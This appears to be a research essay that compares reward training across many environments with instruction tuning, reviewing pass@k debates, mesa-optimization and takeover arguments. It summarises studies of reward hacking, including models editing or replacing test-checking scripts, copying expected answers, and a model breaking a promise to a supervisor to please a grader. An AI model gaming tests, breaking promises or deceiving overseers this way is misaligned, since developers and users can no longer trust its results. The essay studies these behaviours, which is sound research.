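In one experiment, a model was trained on 500,000 problems from five of six categories, leaving out captioning and instruction following. Its score in the omitted category still fell from 64.8 to 26.8, because it had begun answering everything tersely. Changing the system prompt and the answer format brought the score back to 47.7, so more than half of the loss came from how the model responded rather than from lost ability. Adding captioning and instruction problems to the training set, with a language model judging the answers, raised the score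 to 70.6.

In the other experiment, they left out knowledge and recognition. This time, training on the remaining categories raised the score in the omitted one by 1.9 points, about the same as the 1.8 points it gained when it was included. Knowledge problems may have more in common with the others. When Sarch and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a category from the skills in a model's reasoning, it was right 77% of the time overall but only 59% for knowledge, which it often confused with locating and counting objects.

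Sarch and colleagues present their results as extending the lesson of FLAN to training with rewards. The need for a balanced training mixture does carry over, which matters to anyone who wants one model to do many things. But FLAN's best-known result was improvement on task types absent from training, and on such tasks Vero has one small gain and one very large loss.

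## How learning from rewards changes what a task count means

FLAN's 62 datasets and Vero's 59 are similar in number, but a model learns from a dataset differently in the two kinds of training. Every FLAN example came with an answer for the model to learn. Under rewards, the model has to produce its own attempts at a problem, and it usually learns something only if some attempts score higher than others. We can't tell from the number of tasks how often that happens, or whether the scores are right.

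### Tasks that produce a learning signal

A common algorithm for training language models with rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at each problem, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO then gives the attempt an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight attempts is right, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others gets −0.38. If four are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. When all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

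Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt (its pass rate). All eight attempts succeed with probability $p^8$ and all eight fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, so the chance of a signal is

$$S(p) = 1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

Now take 100 tasks with one problem each, and let the model go through them once:

| Tasks | Pass rate | Chance of a signal | Expected number with a signal |
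|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 99.2% | 39.7 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The model learns from about 42 of the 100 tasks, and it already gets nearly all of those right half the time. Instruction tuning would provide a target for all 100. Adding another 100 tasks with a pass rate of 0.001 would double the task count, but on average the model would learn from less than one of them in each pass through the tasks.

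More attempts help, at a price. If the pass rates stayed the same, about 59 of the tasks would have given a signal at least once after ten passes. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many attempts it takes on average to get at least one success and one failure:

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1.$$

This comes to three attempts at a pass rate of 0.5, about 100 at 0.01 and about 1,000 at 0.001.

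Pass rates also change during training. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks at 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model can learn some of the 0% tasks once it has improved on the others. The same person might drop a task once its pass rate reached about 70%, presumably because the model has less left to learn from it, since by the formula the task would still give a signal 94% of the time.

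Developers have several ways to get more out of a set of tasks. *DAPO* (2025) describes a method that discards problems on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and proposes giving hard problems more attempts instead. RLVE adjusts the difficulty of its problems to suit the model.

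The formula also assumes pass-or-fail rewards. In NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the reward for a program is the share of tests it passes, so attempts can earn different rewards even when none passes every test. An algorithm that gives every failure a reward of −1, without comparing rewards within the group, can still learn when all eight attempts fail, by making those answers less likely.

For the most part, the comparison with instruction tuning still holds if we count only the tasks on which the model's attempts get different scores. That count depends on the model, the number of attempts and the stage of training. But the tasks left out tend to be the ones least like what the model can already do, so the tasks it learns from may be less varied than the full list.

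### Whether rewards can add to the base model

Training a model on its own attempts can only reinforce what the model already sometimes does. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward training therefore mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

They compared models before and after reward training by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 1%, that chance reaches 92% in 256 attempts, so a large $k$ reveals abilities that a single attempt would usually miss.

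The comparison covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. In another run, training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

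Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that training had not introduced new ways of reasoning, though they tested this on only two contest problems.

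By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model given supervised training on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did clearly better than its base model at both small and large $k$. Worked solutions can contain methods the model would never have tried, while a pass or fail gives at most one bit of information about an attempt the model has already made.

The best-known reply is ProRL, the long training project that produced one of RLVE's starting models. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL reported that the set of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar ones, but levelled off on others.

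*Scaling Up RL* describes a similar run, which took about 16,000 GPU hours. Such training often penalizes a model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. The NVIDIA researchers periodically replaced that copy with a more recent one so that the model could keep changing. One-attempt scores rose by 54.8 points on logic puzzles, compared with 14.7 in mathematics and 13.9 in coding. The starting model might still have solved the same puzzles given hundreds of attempts, which one-attempt scores don't measure.

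In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides by studying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In one experiment, they pretrained small networks to classify images, with some classes much more common than others, and then trained them with rewards. Further training on the common classes narrowed the range of images a network could get right given several attempts. Training on the rare classes widened it at first, but after long training the network began to forget the common ones. Networks that began reward training with random weights did not show this narrowing. Nguyen and colleagues argue that language models behave similarly, and that rewards can extend what a model can do where the base model is weak, but forgetting can hide any gains on hard problems where the base model is already strong.

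Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found such hidden gains in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average one-attempt score on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards does not learn from these problems, so part of the limit that Yue and colleagues found may come from the usual algorithms.

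Other recent results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the original pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Its one-attempt score rose by 2.1 points, but the base model still solved more problems in 64 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that earlier supervised training causes this pattern. Models that had already learned solutions to the same questions only became more reliable under rewards, whereas reward training straight from a pretraining checkpoint also raised pass@32. But Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments also started from base models with no supervised stage, so earlier supervised training can't be the whole explanation unless pretraining had already included many worked solutions.

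A little supervision may be enough to get past the limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, chose 20 problems that a model solved only after more than 32 attempts or failed in all 256. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then continued with rewards, and did this three times. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

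Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking, training never makes an impossible answer possible. In practice, a model with a pass rate of one in a thousand on a problem will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. If training raises that rate to one in two, Yue and colleagues could fairly call it sharpening, but users would see the model solve a problem it almost never solved before.

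A new supervised task can teach the model a method from outside, while a new environment mostly selects among things the model already tries. This difference weakens the analogy, mainly the claim that both kinds of training generalize for the same reason. Dependence on pretraining alone doesn't distinguish them, since *LIMA* (Zhou et al.) argues that instruction tuning also relies mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. The claim that more tasks raise held-out scores is less affected, because those scores usually come from one attempt, and a model that becomes more reliable at many kinds of work may well do better on them.

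This limit does not apply to all learning from rewards. XLand's agents began with random weights and learned to play from rewards, presumably because even unskilled actions sometimes reach an easy goal. Random text almost never solves a mathematics problem, so a language model depends much more on its starting weights.

### Wrong labels and flawed graders

Both kinds of training data contain mistakes. If an instruction-tuning example gives "4, 9, 7" as the sorted version of 9, 4, 7, training makes that wrong answer more likely. The mistake stays the same throughout training, and correct examples counteract it. In reward training, a flawed grader can reward any attempt that exploits the flaw, including behavior that nobody put into the data. Once the model produces such an attempt, training makes it more frequent, so the flaw does more damage as training goes on.

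Suppose a coding model edits the tests instead of fixing the bug in 1% of its attempts, and the grader accepts this. On a task the model solves properly half the time, edited tests account for about 2% of the rewarded attempts. On a task it solves properly one time in a thousand, they account for about 91%. Training with a flawed grader is therefore most likely to reinforce the wrong behavior on the hardest tasks, where a rare success that looks like a new ability may be an exploit.

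Bad supervised data can also do harm. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics solutions of different quality. A lower-quality set reduced the model's score on a programming benchmark from 37.5% to 20.4%, while long solutions with verified answers raised it to 55.1%. The two sets also differed in whether they included detailed reasoning, so the gap can't be attributed to wrong answers alone.

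Wrong answers can even be useful for training. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers to a supervised training set of about 39,000 correct ones, and the model got better at general reasoning. They suggest that many of the wrong attempts still contained correct steps. A grader that checks only the final answer would give those steps no credit.

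A grader that makes random mistakes mostly adds noise rather than causing reward hacking, because no strategy reliably benefits from the mistakes. Chen and colleagues also point out that a math verifier rewards putting the answer in the expected place, as well as getting it right. They think this explains part of the quick improvement others have seen even with imperfect rewards. If they're right, the model has learned something useful, but it's closer to the answer formats learned in instruction tuning than to better reasoning.

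Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, even though models have become less prone to it over the past year. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader robust. Interviewees also gave other reasons why a large collection of tasks can be less useful than its size suggests. Many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful. A task with a pass rate of zero may be impossible, and the only way to be sure is to have another person solve it without seeing the answer. One researcher wanted tasks that build on common skills rather than unrelated ones, which is hard to reconcile with judging a collection by its variety alone.

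Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and a very complex software task can cost $20,000, which gives some idea of the work involved. They said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing them and checking their work. Many interviewees sell environments, so they benefit if customers worry about quality, but those from AI developers, who pay for the tasks, had similar complaints. The article gives no figures for how many graders are flawed.

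The interviews also describe a practical advantage of supervised training. One good attempt is enough for a training example, so a developer can use a task with an unreliable grader as long as someone can recognize a good solution. Reward training needs a grader that correctly scores any attempt the model might make.

Adding tasks reduces the effect of mistakes only if the mistakes differ. If a thousand coding environments all run their tests in the same way, editing the tests may work in every one of them, while each real bug needs its own fix. Adding more such environments would then reward the exploit more consistently than any particular skill, much as adding CoinRun levels kept rewarding agents for running to the right. Shared errors in instruction-tuning labels can also teach a general bad habit, but only one that is already in the labels, whereas a model trained on rewards can find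 an exploit that nobody demonstrated. This difference weakens the analogy between the two kinds of training. A hundred environments with independently tested graders could easily be worth more than a thousand that share an exploit.

### Rules learned from one version of a task

The differences so far make extra tasks look less valuable under rewards than under instruction tuning. The main evidence against this comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which compared supervised and reward training on the same tasks.

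One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was to find a route through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". Both tasks had text and image versions. For the image versions, Chu and colleagues also tested the model on cards of the other colour and routes in new cities.

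They started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, gave it some supervised training, and then continued with either more supervised training or rewards, using equal amounts of computing. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Starting point | More supervised training | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Routes as text, new directions | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
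| Routes as images, new directions | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Routes as images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reward training improved every score, while supervised training lowered every one, but some of the gains were modest. In the text card game, the gain on new values also depended on letting the model see the verifier's response and try again. The gain was 0.5 points with one verification step and 6.0 with ten. Reward training without the first supervised stage failed completely, because the model's output rambled and the verifier could not find an answer to score. Reward training also did not fix a model that had already overfitted to the training rule.

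Chu and colleagues tested models on variants of a single task and did not vary the number of tasks. Their result is about how much a model learns from narrow data, whereas instruction tuning is supervised training on broad data. FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions had already shown that supervised training can generalize to new kinds of task, so the paper's title, "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes", can't be a general rule.

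Some later studies agree with Chu and colleagues. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), models learned to work out what characters in a story believe. In unfamiliar settings, accuracy fell by 2.4% after reward training and 7.1% after supervised training. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that training on mathematics with rewards preserves a model's other skills better than supervised training does, though it improves them only a little.

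The most direct challenge is *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025). Lin and colleagues used a similar card game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. After ordinary supervised training, a Qwen model solved 98% of familiar Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the moves, for example to A, B, C and D. When the prompt gave new names but the game accepted only the old ones, the model solved 93%. It could still play well, but it had learned to ignore the move names in the prompt, which never changed during training.

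Using different random words for the moves in each training example largely fixed this. Adding written-out reasoning also helped with harder puzzles:

| Training of the Qwen model | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as letters | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| With varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 9% |
| With varied prompts and reasoning | 100% | 97% | 40% |
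| Rewards, after brief supervised training | 90% | 76% | 10% |

Training on varied prompts let models handle new instructions but not harder puzzles. This fits Zhang and colleagues' string-rewriting experiments, in which networks generalized only along the dimensions that varied in training. The table has no reward run with varied prompts, so the comparison with rewards is less even.

The length of training also matters. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass on about 20,000 worked mathematics solutions, it gained little outside mathematics and got worse at some things. After eight passes, its score on difficult science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9%, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. A researcher who stopped early could have concluded that supervised training doesn't transfer.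 *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise suggests that unfavorable training conditions may cause poor generalization. But the longer training also made Ren and colleagues' models less safe, and weaker models mostly learned to write longer answers.

Hou and colleagues compared reward training with supervised training on different amounts of data. Earlier comparisons often gave supervised training one solution per problem, while reward training had eight attempts to learn from. In their tests, reward training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised training with one solution per problem did worse. Supervised training nearly caught up when it had as many correct solutions as the reward run had produced. It did about as well as reward training when its number of examples matched the reward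 run's total attempts, right and wrong, and better when the examples came from a mixture of sources. The larger sets contained more of the rarer solution methods, and Hou and colleagues think this is why they helped.

Rewards may have a real advantage on narrow tasks, which would strengthen the case for expecting them to generalize. But the advantage shrinks or disappears as supervised data becomes more varied, and large collections of tasks are supposed to provide that variety. Some of the supervised data also came from models trained with rewards. Lin and colleagues took their written-out reasoning from a model that had trained on the same games with rewards, and nine tenths of Hou and colleagues' best mixture came from their reward-trained model. Rewards may help here more by producing many different correct solutions than by being a better way to learn from them.

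## Does success on unseen tasks show general steering?

The third claim in the analogy is that training with rewards in enough environments gives a model general steering, the ability to bring about a specified outcome even in unfamiliar settings. People who make this claim often also predict which outcome the model will pursue. That is a separate matter, because a model could be equally good at bringing about what its users ask for or something nobody wanted.

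### Why varied tasks might favor search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed argument that variety produces steering, and it predates most of the models in these experiments. The paper discusses when training will produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that itself searches through possible actions for ones that score well on some internal objective, rather than a collection of heuristics tuned in advance. A few rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so search would add nothing, but chess has far too many positions to prepare for, and the best programs look ahead during the game.

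Their model of this trade-off measures work in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. Training has $P$ bits to spend on $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of search in whatever situation it meets. The remaining bits go into heuristics and have to be divided among all the situations, so the total for each one is

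$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Training favors the $x$ that makes this total largest. An extra bit of search helps in every situation, so it is worth adding if it takes fewer than $N$ bits to build. Suppose, for illustration, that $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$. With two situations, the best choice is one bit of search and about 5,000 bits of heuristics for each situation. With 100 situations, it is 50 bits of search and 75 bits of heuristics for each. With 200, all 10,000 bits go into building search.

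However, $N$ can be much smaller than the number of environments. A thousand software environments that all reward reading error messages and checking the result don't need a thousand different policies, and heuristics can do well on many of them. Hubinger and colleagues call theirs a toy model with questionable assumptions. They also point out that training improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.

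Even a network that does search may pursue something other than the reward. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might look for red things instead if every door in its training mazes is red. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that complex environments make such proxies more likely, because an agent that pursues one doesn't have to keep working out what leads to the reward. More variety in training could therefore make search more likely, but also increase the number of wrong goals an agent could learn.

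Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, considers building very powerful AI by training one network on a wide variety of difficult tasks, from software development to writing novels, with human feedback as a reward. Cotra expects this to produce a capable planner that also understands the people who score it. Because those people make mistakes, a model that predicts their judgments and acts to please them would sometimes earn more reward than an honest one. Cotra argues that a sufficiently powerful model of this kind would have reason to take control from its developers, since this would secure its rewards or help with almost any other ambitious goal.

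Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make steering central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world, and argue that training on hard problems favors whatever keeps a system going until it succeeds. But they expect the system's eventual aims to be strange, because many different drives could have done well in training. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay responding to this concern, describes the feared result as a tangle of inhuman drives and heuristics that happened to earn rewards. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book concludes that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default.

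Yudkowsky and Soares' argument depends on persistence carrying over from training to very different settings, not on a model caring about reward. The evidence for this carryover is mixed. The Corecraft agent worked through more steps on unfamiliar software and did better, while Pang and Wang's model often abandoned a working method when the problems changed.

### What rewards do to a network

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes that training with rewards naturally produces a system that wants reward. A reward strengthens the computations that led to a successful attempt, and the network doesn't need any concept of reward for that to happen. An agent that earned its rewards by eating pizza, for example, may just have learned to pursue pizza. Turner would call it a reward optimizer if it reliably preferred reward without pizza to pizza without reward.

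In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the results of its actions. GRPO is one of them, so the argument applies to much of current language model training.

Turner is right about the mechanism, but the mechanism doesn't settle what the network learns. Working out what the grader will score highly is often a good way to earn rewards, and when it succeeds, training strengthens it as it would any useful computation. A simple training algorithm can also produce a network that runs a more complex one. Hubinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks learned optimization algorithms. Turner's argument weakens the case for expecting reward-seeking by default but doesn't rule it out.

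Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, challenge a different step. Some writers worry about schemers, models that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to pursue others. They argue that training is more likely to produce a schemer than a non-schemer because a schemer could have almost any ulterior goal, while far fewer goals would lead a model not to scheme. Belrose and Pope answer that the same kind of counting would predict that neural networks never generalize. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to label a thousand new photographs as cats or dogs, and nearly all of them mislabel about half the photographs. Networks trained on other photographs do far better, because training is much more likely to find some solutions than others that fit the data equally well.

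This is a good objection to treating every possible goal as equally likely. It is less reassuring about any particular goal, because the training method can also be biased toward the wrong one, as it was when the CoinRun agents ran past the moved coin. Defenders of the counting argument also reply that overfitting was a serious problem until researchers learned to prevent it, and that nobody has comparably reliable methods for goals. Counting possible goals can't settle the matter, because the answer depends on what training excludes and what the network learns easily.

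### Which policies survive more environments

What training excludes is the easier part to make precise. Let $S_i$ be the set of policies that score above some high threshold in environment $i$. A policy that does well in all $n$ training environments must belong to the intersection

$$S_1\cap S_2\cap\cdots\cap S_n.$$

Adding an environment can shrink this set or leave it unchanged. It removes a heuristic only if the heuristic scores badly there.

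Suppose a model trains in three environments, and in each one a checking script in the model's own folder determines the reward. The model has to fix a bug in the first, calculate totals for a spreadsheet in the second, and set up a server that can answer new requests in the third. Six policies might do as follows:

| Policy | Bug | Spreadsheet | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the software tests as "skipped" | Passes | Fails | Fails |
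| Copy expected answers out of the script | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Skip tests for bugs, copy answers for spreadsheets, set up servers properly | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Replace the script with one that always reports success | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Do what the request asks for | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Work out what the grader rewards and do that | Passes | Passes | Passes |

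All six policies succeed in the first environment. The first policy fails on the spreadsheet and the second fails on the server, so variety rules out two narrow tricks. But one of the remaining policies just uses a different method in each environment. It might fail in a fourth environment, though a policy with more methods could succeed there too.

A model that always replaces the checking script would still earn reward in a thousand more environments with the same flaw. One environment whose checker runs on a separate, protected computer would rule out that policy. But the model could still learn to replace the script wherever possible and do the work everywhere else. To rule that out too, developers need an environment where the model can replace the script but loses reward for doing so.

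The last two policies are the hardest to separate. Both earn full reward when the grader rewards what the request asks for, but the policy that follows the grader earns more when the grader rewards something else. A capable model that always predicts the grader correctly belongs to every $S_i$, so adding more rewarded environments cannot exclude it.

The intersection contains the policies that training could produce, but we can't predict from it alone which one training will produce. In practice, a policy that fails in one environment out of a thousand loses very little average reward. Training may also find some successful policies much more easily than others. For example, doing the task might be much easier to learn than predicting a grader, in which case training would favor the intended policy even though the rewards do not.

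Environments can also share flaws even when researchers have tried to make them different. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, describes a set of coding problems with several kinds of tests, designed so that no single exploit would work on all of them. The only thing the tests had in common was that each was a command that returned 0 if the solution passed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b learned to replace the program that ran these commands with a dummy that always returned 0. This had not become its main exploit by the end of training, but Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with a longer run.

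### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Accuracy on unseen tasks suited the early instruction-tuning studies, which tested whether a model could do a new task from a description. It reveals much less about what a model pursues. A model that sorts 9, 4, 7 correctly follows the instruction, earns the reward and does what the developers intended, so its score would be the same whichever of these it was aiming for.

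We can tell whether a model is following the user or satisfying a grader only when the two conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones. The OpenAI model being tested decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4. An ordinary accuracy score would count this as failing a very easy task. The researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

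Putting such conflicts in the prompt is an unreliable test, because capable models may recognize it and behave accordingly. Højmark and colleagues instead change what the model believes about its grader. They train one copy on invented articles, papers and textbooks in which the grader rewards some feature $f$, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, while another authority prefers the opposite. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. They then measure

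$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers the opposite}).$$

If the documents only made $f$ more familiar, both copies would use it more, and the gap would stay near zero. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other authority.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reward training, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing and a company leadership that values honesty, or the reverse. An earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the rates were 87%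 and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

On 14 coding tests, the gaps involving the grader changed much more during training than the gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership. This suggests that the late version had not simply absorbed the documents better. It is good evidence that reward training can make a model more responsive to what it believes graders want, which is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Turner's argument. However, the researchers compared different amounts of training, not different numbers of environments. Their measure also doesn't show whether a model values approval for itself or uses it to protect another aim, and they stress that a model may follow graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

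### Reward hacking in held-out environments

Reward hacking also helps show what a model carries over from training to new tasks. If the model has learned only one exploit, it should stop hacking where that exploit doesn't work. If it has learned to pursue the score, it should look for another exploit.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that holds its answer and the file that tests it. An attempt counts as a hack if it passes the test without solving the original problem. Only two of eight models learned to hack from rewards alone. The researchers then gave the others supervised training on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, and 1.2% of those solutions were hacks. After reward training, one of these models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, hacked 96% of the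 time.

On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of hacks among this model's solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38%. For a related coding model, it rose from 4% to 41%. The first model had overwritten the test in the number game, whereas hacking on HumanEval usually meant copying the visible tests' expected answers into the program. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit rewards rather than one technique.

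That is plausible, but both settings involve short Python programs with visible tests. Some models also got worse at solving the number game without hacking as they learned to hack, and copying a known answer is an easy option for a model that has become worse at the game. A language model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

Transfer was less even in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026). The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model, in some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. They tested it on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by hacking or by treating the test cases specially. The hack rate rose from 3% to 38% on short programming problems, but only slightly on larger software-repair tasks and on written tasks with an exploitable scoring rule,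 such as a thank-you note scored by counting grateful phrases.

Khursheed and colleagues trained other copies of the model to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to hack in code, even when about a quarter of each training step rewarded them for following the rules in conversation. But on the written tasks, they hacked about half as often as the copy without the rules. The models seem to have learned both to hack and to follow the rule against it mainly in situations like those where they were rewarded for doing so.

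Yudelson and Ivanov draw a similar conclusion from larger models. They trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 in a varied set of hackable coding environments. Both models then hacked more often in new environments and sometimes found new exploits. In one test, the model could raise its score by getting more processors than it was supposed to have, but it found a different exploit, doing the long calculations in advance and reusing the results. In a maze environment where the model could read and exploit a reward file, however, it seldom looked for the file. When it did, it exploited the reward successfully. It often tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped.

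Yudelson and Ivanov argue that if the models had learned a general drive for reward, hacking should have risen fairly evenly wherever a score could be gamed. It rose most in tests that resembled training or made the scoring obvious, so they think the models learned a set of exploits and a mild tendency to use them. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A model with a general drive for reward could also give uneven results if it was bad at exploring, and a slight penalty on long responses may have discouraged the models from exploring.

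Højmark and colleagues tested two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research, apparently the same ones that Yudelson and Ivanov had trained. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that GPT-OSS-120b's grader gap on one coding feature was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the hacking version. Kimi K2.5's gap changed much less. These results are only limited evidence against the toolkit explanation, because the model in the maze had to discover what would earn a reward, while the invented documents had already supplied that information. A model may consistently follow a grader's preferences when it knows them, yet be poor at discovering them.

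Of these experiments, only *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) compares training in one domain with training in several. Its three domains are gaming code tests, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and writing needlessly long answers. Training a model to game code tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%, so the effects transferred between quite different kinds of task. Training in all three domains had a larger effect than training in any one, but left no domain for a held-out test.

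None of these studies trained comparable models in, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 hackable environments and tested them in the same unseen ones. They show that hacking can transfer, but not that more variety makes it transfer further. It is uncertain whether more variety would increase or reduce transfer. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that their environments may not have been varied enough to teach a general drive. They also consider the opposite possibility, that a model with one or two exploits might come to see itself as a reward hacker, while a model that needs many exploits learns them separately.

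### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would start from one pretrained model and train separate copies in 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, chosen at random from independent sources. Every copy would get the same number of problems and updates, with pass rates kept similar. Another set of copies would train in the same environments with one flaw added to every grader, such as a checking script the model can edit. A third set would get supervised training on successful attempts, to show whether any effect depends on rewards.

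All the copies would then face the same 50 held-out environments, which should have unfamiliar tools and not closely resemble any training environment. Each environment would come in three versions. In the ordinary version, the grader rewards the requested outcome. In the blocked version, the usual route fails partway through. For example, the mail server is down, but the contract still has to arrive by Friday. In the conflict version, the researchers use contrasting documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than the requested outcome.

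| What the model has learned | Ordinary | Blocked | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific heuristics | Succeeds where a heuristic fits | Usually fails | Keeps its habits, whatever the grader rewards |
| Steering toward the request | Succeeds | Finds another route | Follows the request |
| Steering toward the reward | Succeeds | Finds another route | Follows the grader |

The blocked version tests whether the model can steer, and the conflict version tests what it steers toward. If the third claim is correct, success in the blocked version should rise with the number of training environments and catch up with success in the ordinary version. If only success in the ordinary version rises, a growing collection of heuristics explains the results better. The obstacles would have to differ from those in training, because the model could also learn "try another tool" as a heuristic.

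The copies trained with flawed graders would test the intersection argument. If the argument is right, they should keep using the shared exploit however many environments they train in, but should use exploits that work in only a few environments less often as more environments are added.

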